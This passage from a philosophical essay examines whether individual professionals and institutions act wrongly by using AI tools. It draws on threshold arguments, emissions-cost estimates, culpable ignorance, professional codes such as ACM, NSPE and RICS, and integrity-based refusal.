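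### Buffers

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that a person's chance of reaching a threshold may be far lower than Kagan's calculation suggests. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest as fuel. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows these figures knows that the month's sales are very unlikely to be exactly 18,001. For each sale to add one T-shirt on average, the chance of that would have to be 1 in 5,000, and it is much smaller.

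Budolfson thinks many real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat they don't sell as food, and some of it becomes dog food. Some ranchers rent grazing land under a limited number of government permits and raise as many cattle as the permits allow, even if the price of beef changes slightly.

Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, illustrates the scale with the meat company Tyson, which produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in 2013. If Tyson cut production only when monthly sales fell by 5%, sales would have to fall by about 8 million chickens. The chance that one customer's decision brings the drop to exactly that number is tiny. Nefsky adds that even then Tyson might not cut production by the full amount, because it could advertise more or look for new buyers.

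We can state the disagreement in terms of p, the chance that one more request triggers a harm of size H. The expected harm is then p × H. Kagan takes p to be 1 in N, where N is the number of requests between one trigger and the next. This is reasonable if the total number of requests is hard to predict and could easily fall on either side of many triggers. If a company gets a billion requests a day, give or take 50 million, and adds machines for every additional million, the total is about as likely to be just below a trigger as anywhere else. But if the company already has enough machines for 1.5 billion requests and adds more only above that level, p is practically zero.

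The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whose calculation about chickens was one of Budolfson's targets, replies that objections about complicated supply chains do not defeat this approach. It does at least matter whether a buffer absorbs a purchase completely or only delays its effect. Richard's unsold T-shirts are gone by the end of the month, so his sales have no effect on the next batch unless they pass 18,000. If he kept the leftovers and printed just enough to replace what he had sold, every sale would eventually lead to another T-shirt.

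### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky mostly agrees with Budolfson about the probabilities but does not conclude that people may do as they like. She thinks someone can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. If enough people stop buying factory-farmed meat, the industry will have to change or shrink. This requires many individuals to stop, and Nefsky regards each person who stops as making real progress towards it, even if the industry would do exactly the same without that person.

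On Nefsky's view, some contributions are useless. Suppose two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten, and a third has only a quarter. Fifteen dollars buys three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth, so Nefsky sees no moral reason to put it in just to take part. Donating a pint of water would also be useless if a reliable machine were going to fill the cart anyway.

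This is why Nefsky thinks that participation cannot replace effects in explaining what people should do. If adding a pint of water is useless, it is hard to see why it counts as doing one's part. If the point is only to show concern, a person could keep the water and hold up a banner. Similarly, someone who avoided a chatbot only to express disapproval of the company could express it just as well by writing a letter, and keep using the chatbot.

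*Rainy Day Thoughts on AI*, a blog post about whether to use the technology, replies more briefly to the claim that one person's refusal makes no difference. It says that one raindrop won't wear away a mountain either. This is closer to Parfit's view than to Nefsky's, because a raindrop presumably does remove a little rock. The post still calls refusing to use AI "righteous but ineffective".

Nefsky has to explain why anyone should help if the result will be the same. *What is the point of helping?* (2019), a reply in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, concludes that even if we sometimes have a reason to act in such cases, it cannot be the one she identifies. It is also unclear how strong the reason is. Avoiding one chatbot prompt and closing a coal-fired power station might both count as helping to prevent a disaster, but they cannot be equally important. The strength of the reason has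 to depend on how much the act contributes, which brings back much of Kagan's calculation. Nefsky's view may still show that the consultant has some reason to cut down, but not that the reason is strong.

### Electricity now, data centres later

Budolfson also applies his argument to electricity, saying that turning off the lights at home has practically no expected effect on how much power the power stations produce, because the change is too small for them to measure. This seems to be his weakest example. Shops can throw away unsold chickens, but a grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators have to match what customers use from moment to moment. When customers draw more power, the generators slow down very slightly and control systems increase the generators' output. Even if those systems ignore very small changes, the load varies so much that any one customer might push it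 past the point where they respond. Kagan's assumption therefore looks about right for electricity.

Answering a request uses electricity immediately, so it raises expected emissions unless the extra power is clean. The increase may be somewhat smaller than the average emissions per request, because chips process many requests together and some of the equipment would be running anyway. When a service is at full capacity, one more request may only make somebody else wait.

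Companies build data centres in much larger steps. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, could handle around 100 billion median Gemini prompts a day if it did nothing else. That is enough for two billion people to send 50 each. Alternatively, it could serve about eight million people who use coding agents as heavily as Hausfather did. No company will base its decision to build one on whether the consultant has cancelled a subscription.

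But spare capacity in a data centre carries over from one month to the next, unlike Richard's T-shirts. If demand is growing, each new regular user fills some of that capacity and brings forward the date when the company needs more. Suppose the number of daily requests rises by 10 million every day. A person who adds 50 a day brings that date forward by less than half a second. An average effect can be this small when millions of people share it. Demand for AI is also much harder to predict than Richard's sales, so it is harder to be sure that one is nowhere near a threshold.

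Shortages can break this connection. If developers are already building as fast as the grid allows, a little more demand won't make them build faster, just as with the ranchers who had a fixed number of grazing permits. Training depends even less on individual use, because a company may train a new model to keep up with a rival, and training takes the same resources whether ten million or eleven million people use the result. Over several years, though, companies won't keep building and training for customers they don't have. For someone with a lasting habit, the average is a reasonable estimate of the expected harm, although it is probably too high for construction and training.

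The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about $190 of damage. At that rate, a year of the consultant's prompts would cause about 17 cents of damage, and a year of heavy work with a coding agent about $43. Seventeen cents is worth less than a minute of most professionals' time, so almost any real benefit from the prompts would outweigh the damage.

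### What a university can change

Universities face the same question on a larger scale. The philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, asks whether a single university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI because of the damage to the environment, the treatment of workers and the risks to privacy. He reconstructs the case for restrictions as follows:

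1. Morality gives the university a strong reason to restrict students' use of generative AI severely.
2. Whenever morality gives a university a strong reason for severe restrictions on something, the university has a strong pro tanto reason to impose them.
3. So the university has a strong pro tanto reason to restrict students' use severely.

De Fine Licht mainly argues against the claim that there is a strong moral reason. He distinguishes arguments about making a difference, which depend on what the university's own policy changes, from arguments about participation, according to which taking part in a harmful system can be wrong regardless of what it changes. Kutz's principle that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part is an example of the second.

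He argues that companies train general models for everyone, not for a particular university, and would train them without it. He concludes that one university's contribution to climate change is "effectively zero", and thinks that considering expected harm gives basically the same result. He allows that water might be an exception, because students' use might have a real effect on consumption. Even then, a ban might not help, because some students would keep using the models in secret.

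He also considers whether other universities might copy one university's relaxed policy. He thinks they could if that university were Harvard or MIT, but not if it were less prestigious.

He replies to the participation arguments in part by saying that the harms are not built into the technology. Companies could pay workers properly, and a university could choose better suppliers and press for improvements. He also argues that the participation arguments lead to an absurd conclusion. Mining companies extract many of the materials in computers in ways that damage the environment and exploit workers. If taking part in such harms were a reason to ban AI, it would also be a reason to ban computers, and universities could hardly teach or do research without them.

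A university could reasonably accept the emissions from its students' AI use for the sake of their education, but it should not treat them as effectively zero when it chooses which tools to buy or how students should use them. If 30,000 students each sent as many prompts as the consultant, they would cause about 27 tonnes of emissions a year, roughly as much as 39 return flights between San Francisco and New York. At $190 a tonne, that is about $5,100 of damage. If 2,000 of them used coding agents heavily instead, those students alone would cause about 450 tonnes a year, or $86,000 of damage.

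The exception for water also creates a problem for de Fine Licht. If students' requests are numerous enough to affect how much cooling water a data centre uses, they must also affect its electricity use, because the electricity produces the heat that the water removes. He could reply that the water matters more because a dry town may have little to spare, while the emissions spread over the whole planet. That is a good reason to worry more about water in some places, but it doesn't reduce the emissions to zero.

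The comparison with computers works only against the view that a strong reason against a tool always requires a ban. A pro tanto reason counts against using a tool but can be outweighed. A university has such a reason not to buy computers made from badly mined metals, but it is outweighed because the university can't function without computers. The reason still affects what the university should do. It could keep its laptops for six years instead of three, or ask manufacturers where they get their cobalt. The same principle can also lead to different decisions about computers and AI, since a university can manage without generated pictures on its posters much more easily than without email.

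De Fine Licht's positive suggestions fit this view quite well. He thinks universities plausibly have a responsibility to work against exploitation, and that several of them acting together could put pressure on AI companies, which want to sell to them and hire their graduates. One member of a group of 20 universities has a much better chance of affecting a negotiation than one customer among hundreds of millions, so a university would have less reason to object that its joining makes no difference. Asking for better terms is also far less burdensome than a ban, so even a modest chance of success could justify it.

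### Using a model and supporting the industry

In *Against Vibes Part 2*, an essay from March 2026, the computer scientist William Bowman gives a different reason why individual use may be harmless. He believes the AI industry does serious harm by taking power away from workers and building data centres without regard for the resources they use. But he argues that companies do these things and will not stop because one person stops using a model. He thinks people have a duty not to empower the industry, which is different from a duty not to use its products.

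Bowman thinks that people empower the industry when they use its models uncritically, repeat its claims in news reports, or help deploy the technology widely. A journalist who never uses a chatbot but reprints a company's sales pitch may do more for the company than a consultant who uses one to tidy paragraphs and tells clients how often it makes mistakes.

He then argues that even paying for a subscription gives the industry no real support, because investors and lenders, not its small revenue, keep it going. He suggests that the industry would be just as powerful if everyone on Earth boycotted it, and might even be better off, since most subscriptions appear to lose money.

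A lot depends on this premise, because Bowman cannot defend a subscription by saying that it does only a tiny amount of harm. He holds that causing any harm, however small, is unethical if the person could have avoided causing any. He also refuses to weigh harms against benefits. Kagan could say that saving a few hours of work is worth a few cents of expected harm, but for Bowman the harm has to be zero.

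Late 2026 figures for OpenAI do not support the premise. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, customers covered nearly half of its costs. Bowman is right that the company still depended heavily on outside money. But if all its customers had left, it would have been $10 billion a quarter worse off, minus what it spends on serving them, and investors would have lost their main reason to expect a profit one day.

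An overall loss also doesn't show that each subscription loses money. The company's costs include research and training, which it would pay for even if one subscriber left. Someone who pays $20 a month and sends a few dozen short prompts a day probably costs much less than $20 to serve, but someone who runs coding agents all day for the same fee may well cost more. So the heavy user does more damage to the climate but is less likely to support the company financially.

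One $20 subscription brings in $60 a quarter, or about one part in 170 million of OpenAI's quarterly revenue. The threshold argument applies to revenue as it does to emissions. No investor will notice the $60, but investors watch the total. In December 2026, *Fortune* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

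Bowman concedes part of this in an addendum. He accepts that using a model may provide usage figures that encourage further investment, and calls this argument "pretty compelling". The argument also applies to free accounts, since they still count as users. Bowman mostly refuses to pay, and treats the cost to the companies of his free access as a small bonus. That bonus may be worth less to him than the extra user is to them. He has no qualms about models that run on his own hardware, because the company gets no money or usage figures from them, though they still use electricity.

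## How much should professionals find out about the tools they use?

Many people who use a chatbot at work have never asked who labelled its training data or how much electricity it uses. If they turn out to be contributing to serious harm, their ignorance may excuse them, to a degree that depends on how much they should have found out.

### Choosing not to know

Holly Smith's "benighting acts", by which people leave themselves ignorant of a wrong they later commit, can be ordinary. A doctor who stops reading medical journals may later prescribe a harmful drug in good faith. Or suppose a consultant sees a headline about badly paid workers who label descriptions of abuse for a chatbot, and scrolls past because they would rather not know which chatbot it is. A week later they subscribe to that very chatbot. Scrolling past was the benighting act, and the subscription it led to may also be wrong.

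In *Culpable Ignorance*, Smith (1983) asks whether such a person is to blame for the later act as well as the earlier one. On what Smith calls the Conservative position, culpable ignorance is no excuse for the later act. It is a partial excuse on the Moderate position and a full excuse on the Liberal position. On the Liberal position, then, the consultant is to blame only for scrolling past.

These positions differ on the role of luck. Suppose two consultants scroll past the headline and subscribe to different chatbots, and only one of the two companies mistreats its workers. A Conservative would blame that company's customer for more, although both consultants made the same choice without knowing how it would turn out. Smith concluded in 1983 that Conservatives and Moderates could defend their positions only by accepting moral luck, the idea that things outside people's control can affect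 how blameworthy they are. Smith now thinks that even moral luck does not fully support them, and that no argument favours either position. The Liberal position isn't especially lenient, though, because a Liberal would blame both consultants for scrolling past.

### Does blame require a knowing fault?

The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks that ignorance excuses people much more often than we suppose. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs Rosen's argument in ten steps, which come down to these:

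1. People who don't know that they are doing wrong are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing.
2. They are to blame for not knowing only if an earlier fault of theirs led to it, such as a failure to inquire.
3. They are to blame for that failure only if they knew at the time that they ought to inquire, or if not knowing this was also their fault.
4. So blame always has to trace back to a time when they did something despite knowing that they shouldn't.

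Rosen argues that we can never be confident that someone has acted against their own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, because we know too little about what goes on in people's minds, so we should suspend judgement about blame. FitzPatrick replies that people often feel guilty while acting, which is good though fallible evidence that they know better. The consultant who preferred not to know which chatbot it was probably felt a little guilty, and could be to blame even on Rosen's view.

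Rosen's argument matters more for a user who never thought about the subject. Suppose another consultant assumes that chatbots learn automatically and has never considered that people label the data. This consultant never knowingly did wrong, so on Rosen's view they are not to blame for failing to ask or for subscribing.

FitzPatrick rejects this conclusion. He thinks people can be to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to remedy it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so because of a vice such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity. This applies even if they didn't realise they were being lazy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to look into something when, as far as they can see, they have no reason to.

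Many users fall between these two consultants. They vaguely suspect that something may be wrong with how chatbots are made but have never looked into it. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who realises an act might well be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty is not their fault. This seems right, at least when the possible harm is serious and checking is easy. Users who suspect a problem have a reason to check, which users who have never thought of one may lack.

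A user can also know all the facts and still make a moral mistake. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a lord in ancient Sumer who owns slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. Rosen thinks the lord acts wrongly but is not to blame, because it would have taken a moral genius to see the wrong. If he is right, it is easy to excuse a user who knows that companies trained chatbots on books without permission and has concluded, after some thought, that this is acceptable. Judges and philosophers who have studied the question disagree, so a user can get it wrong without being careless. The same reasoning does not excuse a user who sees nothing wrong with leaving traumatised workers without help, because that wrong is easy to see.

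Rosen also considers how much people are obliged to find out. In one example, Ed strays onto private land while walking in the woods. He is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and somehow missed them. He could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office beforehand, but morality requires only ordinary prudence from him. Rosen then supposes that somebody has put a map of the property lines in Ed's backpack without telling him. Ed could have found out very easily, but he had no reason to look. An expert entrusted with a high-stakes decision, by contrast, may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely hard to find out.

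Users of AI are in a similar position to Ed. In 2022 few of them had any reason to ask about data labelling. Since *Time* reported on the Kenyan workers in January 2023, at least those who follow AI news have seen plenty of signs. An ordinarily prudent professional has to pay attention to signs like these, but doesn't have to investigate every piece of software.

### What professional codes require

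Levy's objection is much less convincing when a professional body has told its members to ask about their tools, because they can no longer say they had no reason to. But some codes require members to ask, while others only encourage it or don't mention it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Principle 2.5, as Simon Fraser University presents it to students, is to "give comprehensive and thorough evaluations of computer systems and their impacts", including their possible risks. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*, an article on Linux.com, quotes the more detailed guidance that professionals should be thorough and objective when "evaluating, recommending, and presenting system descriptions and alternatives", and should take "extraordinary care" to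 identify and reduce the risks of machine learning. Under the code, they also "should promote environmental sustainability both locally and globally".

The ACM expresses all of this with "should", but the principle on evaluation still gives a fairly definite responsibility to a programmer who advises an employer on which coding agent to buy. A programmer who left out the agent's known risks would clearly fall short of it. The sentence on sustainability is much vaguer, so it would be hard to show that choosing a particular tool breached it.

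The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) distinguishes more sharply between what it requires and what it encourages. Engineers "shall hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", but they "are encouraged to adhere to the principles of sustainable development". NSPE called the second provision a new professional obligation when it added it in 2006, and holds in a separate position statement that engineers "should adhere" to those principles. But the code only encourages engineers to do so, just as the same section encourages them to take part in civic affairs, so an engineer who never asks about an AI tool's emissions has not broken this provision.

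The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) is the strictest of these bodies. Its global standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect on 9 March 2026. The standard uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for best practice, which may have acceptable alternatives. Its rules on choosing a tool all use "must", and they apply when an AI system will have a material impact on a surveying service.

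Before a firm uses such a system, it must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. The assessment must cover the available alternatives and any "environmental impact information available for all tools being considered". Before buying from a supplier, the firm must also ask in writing about matters including the system's environmental impact, the stakeholders involved in developing it, and the permissions obtained for data about individuals. If the supplier gives little or no information, the firm must identify the resulting risks and record them in a risk register, which it must review at least quarterly.

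These duties require a firm to ask and consider, but not to choose the less harmful tool. A firm could learn that a system runs on power from dirty gas turbines, record this and buy it anyway. Firms don't have to ask specifically what data labellers earn, although they could raise it when they ask about stakeholders. The duties fall on firms. An individual surveyor who uses AI must understand its limitations, its risks of error and bias, and how it uses data, but the minimum knowledge required does not include its environmental effects.

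The UK's Government Digital Service says in draft guidance that government staff "must" use AI "safely, fairly and sustainably". Its more specific instructions are less strict. Staff "need to consider" whether they need AI at all, since a spreadsheet or a search engine might do the job. If they do need it and can choose a model, they should "pick the smallest one which will do what you need", such as Gemini Flash instead of Gemini Pro. The guidance does not require them to ask the supplier anything. It also advises staff not to thank the chatbot, though the choice of model probably matters far more.

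### Are individual users the wrong target?

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) think that advice like this puts the burden on the wrong people. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, they compare it to criticising the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. Companies build chatbots that suggest follow-up questions to keep people engaged, and then users hear that they should save energy by not saying thank you. They argue that figures for the energy used per query also present the problem as one of individual behaviour.

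Maitra and colleagues' main argument is political. They cite research on climate debates which found that public attention is limited, so talk of individual responsibility often displaces talk of systemic change. This suits companies that want to avoid regulation. They want the debate to focus on remedies such as compensation, product recalls and new laws.

In *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact*, Innes (2025) makes a similar complaint about what he calls "green shifting", which moves responsibility from corporations to consumers. He advises British colleges and universities on digital sustainability, and says anxious staff often ask him whether their use of AI contributes to climate change. He thinks it would be more useful to demand energy reporting and cleaner infrastructure from developers.

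The research on climate debates gives campaigners a reason to talk more about companies than about users. It does not show that users have no responsibility, and neither article claims it does. Maitra and colleagues accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI, and they value the efforts of people who choose to use AI less. Innes thinks individual awareness helps build pressure for change. Asking a supplier how much energy its product uses puts pressure on the company, unlike shaming a colleague for using it.

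In 2006, the philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility that focuses mainly on institutions but still gives individuals something to do. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) explains her account and applies it to AI. Young, writing about sweatshops, thought that the usual approach, which she called the liability model, let too many people escape responsibility. Shoppers can say that they did not know how the factory treated its workers, and managers can say that they were following instructions or that competition left them no choice.

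Young wanted to keep the liability model and add what she called a social connection model. On this model, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. The aim is to improve things in future, mostly by reforming institutions together, rather than to blame people for the past. Each person's share depends on their position and power. Even the exploited workers have a share, because they know the conditions best and have the strongest motive to change them, though they may need support from people with more power.

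Ignorance therefore matters less on Young's model. A user who innocently knew nothing about data labelling has an excuse for the past, but is still responsible for helping to change things once they find out.

James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant's study of AI workers, *Feeding the Machine* (2024), describes data annotators, especially in East Africa and South-East Asia, who work very long hours on short contracts under constant surveillance. Buddeberg finds these conditions much like those in the sweatshops Young discusses, but sees differences between AI and the clothing trade. Far fewer people know how much human labour goes into AI, partly because companies deliberately hide it. AI is also hard to avoid, whereas most people in rich countries could easily buy fewer clothes.

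Buddeberg adds to Young's model the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people share responsibility for uncovering problems and bringing them into public discussion. If this is right, finding out how a tool was made is a duty for its users as well as a way to avoid blame. They also have this duty as citizens, because public debate influences regulation. The weakness of this account is that it gives very little guidance on how much any one person should do, though it does imply that a large buyer should do more than a small one.

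### What a buyer can check

Model size is the easiest thing to check, because many services let users choose between a small, fast model and a larger one. Companies often don't publish exact sizes, but price per token is a rough guide. Some users have no choice of model, and the Government Digital Service notes that staff cannot change the one in Microsoft Copilot.

Unlike ordinary subscribers, organisations that buy access to a model through a cloud provider can often choose the region where it runs, and so avoid a grid that depends on coal. They should make sure the contract keeps requests there, because some services send them wherever there is spare capacity.

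Only some suppliers disclose how much energy their models use. A buyer who gets a figure should ask whether it includes training and whether the emissions are location-based.

It is harder to check where the training data came from. In *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to define a fairly made code generator. They reviewed 803 papers, found 71 relevant, and surveyed 32 practitioners. Their definition has 11 dimensions, including consent, intellectual property, labour rights, environmental sustainability and code quality. Most practitioners surveyed thought that no existing model met the definition, or that models met it only partly. The practitioners cared most about the rights of people whose data the models use, intellectual property and the environment, and tended to ignore labour rights.

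The survey's sample was small, and six of the practitioners had asked for their own code to be removed from the Stack, a training collection, so the survey may overstate how much programmers in general care about consent. The Stack contains code under permissive licences, and its developers let programmers check whether their work is included and opt out. Some who opted out objected that this arrangement might still be illegal and morally wrong. The programmers in the survey who had opted out thought proper consent meant being asked first.

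Xu and colleagues also discuss AI bills of materials, which list the components of an AI system. If suppliers provided reliable ones, buyers could learn in minutes what now takes days to find out. But buyers should not simply trust what a supplier says. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as trained only on legal and ethical sources, and Bloomberg then reported that about 5% of the training data had come from another image generator.

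### A test for how much to ask

Ordinary prudence is a vague standard, but it is possible to make it more definite. Once people have some reason to suspect a harm, how much they should find out depends on how severe it would be, how easily they can learn about it, what alternatives they have and how much influence they have over what gets bought. These factors fit into a rough comparison. More inquiry is worthwhile if

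p × H > c

where p is the chance that the answer will change what someone does, H is the harm that the change would prevent, and c is the cost of finding out. Severity and influence over purchasing both raise H. Good alternatives raise p, because a buyer with nowhere else to go is less likely to act on bad news. Ease of finding out lowers c.

The calculation works best for emissions, because nobody can put a convincing price on underpaid labour or missing consent. It also shouldn't be an excuse to avoid unwelcome facts. Someone who avoids an article for fear of having to change their habits expects its contents to matter, which is a reason to read it.

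A freelance editor who pays for one chatbot and sends it 50 short prompts each working day causes about 17 cents of climate damage a year, at the rate used earlier. Finding out which grid powers the chatbot isn't worth even a few minutes. The treatment of workers and authors is a more serious concern, but one subscription has very little influence over it. An hour or so of reading about the main companies before subscribing, and some attention to the news afterwards, seems enough. If a similar tool has a clearly better record, the editor should seriously consider switching. If a client insists on a particular chatbot, the editor has less to decide and so less to find out, but can still tell the client about any serious problem.

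The head of procurement at a company that buys coding agents for 2,000 programmers should find out much more about the tools. If the programmers all use the agents heavily, they will cause about 450 tonnes of emissions a year, which do about $86,000 of damage. If there is a 20% chance that a proper inquiry would lead the company to cut this by 30%, by using smaller models or a cleaner region, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.3 × $86,000, or about $5,200 a year. That would justify several days of work, without counting any benefit to the data labellers, whose treatment a contract of this size might affect.

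So the head of procurement should send suppliers written questions like those RICS requires, even if no professional code applies, and also ask what data labellers earn. An editor whose questions go unanswered has a reasonable excuse for not knowing, because a large company can easily ignore an editor. That excuse is a poor one for the head of procurement, who could have made the answers a condition of the contract or bought from a supplier that gave them. The programmers can mostly rely on the head of procurement's inquiry rather than repeat it, unless they have reason to think nobody carried it out.

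## Should a professional refuse a harmful tool?

Suppose the council's consultant reads about the company behind the chatbot and dislikes how it has treated authors and data labellers. The consultant could stop using the chatbot, use it only for a few jobs where it does little harm, or keep using it while joining other customers to demand changes.

### Declining a tool that works

A tool is harder to give up when it works well. In *Can AI Be Made Ethical?* (2026), Tim Bray, a programmer who helped create the data format XML, accepts that AI can now write good, reliable, well-tested code faster than he can, but he still declines to use it.

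Bray thinks that AI companies built their models by systematically stealing from artists and scientists, and that the models use enough energy to set back the fight against climate change. He also calls the models tools of class war, because companies hope to replace hundreds of millions of office workers with them and because data labellers are paid badly for depressing work.

Bray looks for remedies and finds only one that might work soon. In music, the American societies ASCAP and BMI collect fees from radio stations and concert venues and pass them on to rights holders. If a model could list the sources behind each answer, their authors could receive royalties in the same way, though Bray isn't sure this is technically possible. He had also hoped that companies could save energy by sharing a few large open models, but he then read that 80% to 90% of the energy goes into answering requests,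 so training fewer models would save little.

The energy argument is the weakest of these reasons for one person to abstain. Bray cites an estimate that data centres use 4% or 5% of American electricity, but one person's share of that is tiny. All his objections are also about what an industry does, and he needs a further argument to conclude that he shouldn't open an account. The one he gives is mainly that it would feel "icky". He admits that refusing has a downside, because he expects to spend days writing boring, complicated tests that he would like a computer to write for him.

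Mitchell-Yellin (2024), in *AI is here to stay*, calls it a cop-out to say, as universities and employers often do, that AI is here to stay so people may as well learn to use it. He points out that people will probably always eat meat, but it would be strange if every discussion of the ethics of meat were about how to eat it responsibly. He objects that official guidance covers how to use AI but hardly ever whether to use it. He doesn't want every university to ban AI, and he thinks some uses may be worth their emissions.

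### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that makes better sense of Bray's discomfort. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The colleague replies that the job will then go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

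Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best results overall. They would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people will do if we don't stop them. George has also built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he had to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans changed which act had the best results, his actions would no longer express what he cares about. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning his wholeness as a person more than his honesty.

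An editor who has spent twenty years defending writers' rights could refuse to use a model trained on pirated books for the same sort of reason, even if the refusal changes nothing. Somebody who only mildly dislikes AI companies has much less to lose by using the model. The argument also gives the editor no grounds to expect colleagues to refuse if they don't share the commitment. George, however, would be making the weapons himself, so he is more like an engineer offered a job at an AI company than a customer of one.

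Critics say that George is protecting his own moral purity while other people suffer the consequences. This is fair if his purity is his real concern. It is less fair if he cares about the weapons, which he might show by also campaigning against them. The colleague's plan is also flawed, because George can slow the research only by working less hard than the other chemist would. He would have to take a salary while quietly working slowly on purpose.

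### A duty to oneself

Some people refuse AI because of what it might do to them. In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) argue that students have a moral duty to write their own humanities papers, meaning papers that give or assess reasons for a conclusion that isn't obvious.

One argument starts from the 18th-century philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea of humanity, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. According to this argument, nobody can coherently deny the value of humanity, because anyone who gives reasons for denying it is using that capacity. Kant held that we must respect humanity in ourselves as well as in others. People who let their abilities decline fail to do this, because they become less able to pursue the ends they may later choose.

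Aylsworth and Castro don't think this applies to every ability. We lose nothing essential by writing down an epic poem instead of memorising it, or by letting a phone do arithmetic. But the ability to step back from our desires and judge which ends are worth having is central to being a rational agent, and writing a good philosophy paper exercises it. They accept that oral exams or discussions might exercise it just as well. They also exempt spellcheckers, because the student still supplies the ideas and the words.

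Most professional writing isn't much like a philosophy paper. On this view, a consultant who has a chatbot format a table gives up nothing important. The argument is stronger if the consultant asks the chatbot whether the council should close a library and adopts its answer. Weighing a library against a tax cut is a judgement about ends, and a person who always delegates such judgements may get worse at making them. However, an experienced consultant may need less practice than a student.

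Martin Sticker, in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), thinks we can learn more from Kant's principle about how AI affects other people. Kant also prohibited treating others merely as means, or instruments for our own purposes. Sticker argues that AI may endanger some workers' status as ends in themselves. It may also threaten people's ability to be useful to others on their own terms, which is a good aspect of being a means. For example, an illustrator who values being useful to clients may lose that, as well as the income, to an image generator.

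In *Using AI, Using Humanity*, Aylsworth and Castro (2026) reply to Sticker and list two of his further objections, that their idea of humanity is ambiguous and that their argument absurdly implies every student ought to specialise in the humanities. Their answer to the second is reasonable, since a chemistry student could get enough practice from a few courses or from serious discussion. Sticker's point about workers doesn't conflict with their conclusion, because people can have duties both to themselves and to workers. But for a professional whose judgement is already well trained, the treatment of data labellers is probably the more serious concern.

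### Scientists who do without AI

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 researchers who program as part of their work. Those who had never used AI tools for programming, or had tried them and given up, could explain why in their own words, and 210 did. Of these, 45 gave ethical reasons, and 45 said that relying on AI would stop them from becoming self-sufficient programmers, which is close to Aylsworth and Castro's concern. Some people gave both reasons.

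The 45 respondents who gave ethical reasons were 21% of those who explained why they did not use AI, but only about 5% of everyone surveyed. Of the ethical answers, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 mentioned the conduct of AI companies or how they make their tools. The total may be slightly too high, because O'Brien and colleagues also counted 13 expressions of general mistrust as ethical, including one from a scientist who only thought that machine learning had serious limitations.

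Nearly all the respondents worked at American universities, many were graduate students, and they were not a random sample. The survey took place in July and August 2025. About a fifth of the 210 complained that the tools wasted time, and a similar share that they made mistakes. Both complaints have probably become less common as the tools have improved, but better code doesn't address the objections about the environment or the companies. Only non-users were asked for their reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many scientists share these ethical worries and use AI anyway.

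### One small job on a laptop

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, defends a very limited use of AI in a February 2026 post on his blog, Pluralistic. Before publishing each post, he gives it to an AI model with the instruction "find typos". He runs the model on his own laptop using Ollama, which is free software. It catches three or four real errors a day, and about half of what it flags is correct as written. Doctorow republishes his posts on several sites, largely by hand, and says a typo takes ten times as long to fix at each later stage.

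Doctorow expected some readers to think that the tool's origins made it unusable, and he calls this attitude "purity culture". William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, was a racist, so people who reject technology because of its makers would have to give up their computers. Doctorow thinks it is better to take over a technology and make free versions of it. He also objects that purity culture reduces politics to careful shopping.

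The German critic tante replied to Doctorow two days later in the essay "Acting ethically in an imperfect world". Hong Minhee discusses the exchange in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* (2026) and agrees with tante that Doctorow had caricatured his opponents. The opponents object to the electricity, the unlicensed training data and the treatment of labellers, not to the characters of the people in charge. This seems right, because making a modern chip doesn't depend on Shockley's racism, whereas companies still scrape the web and hire labellers to make new models.

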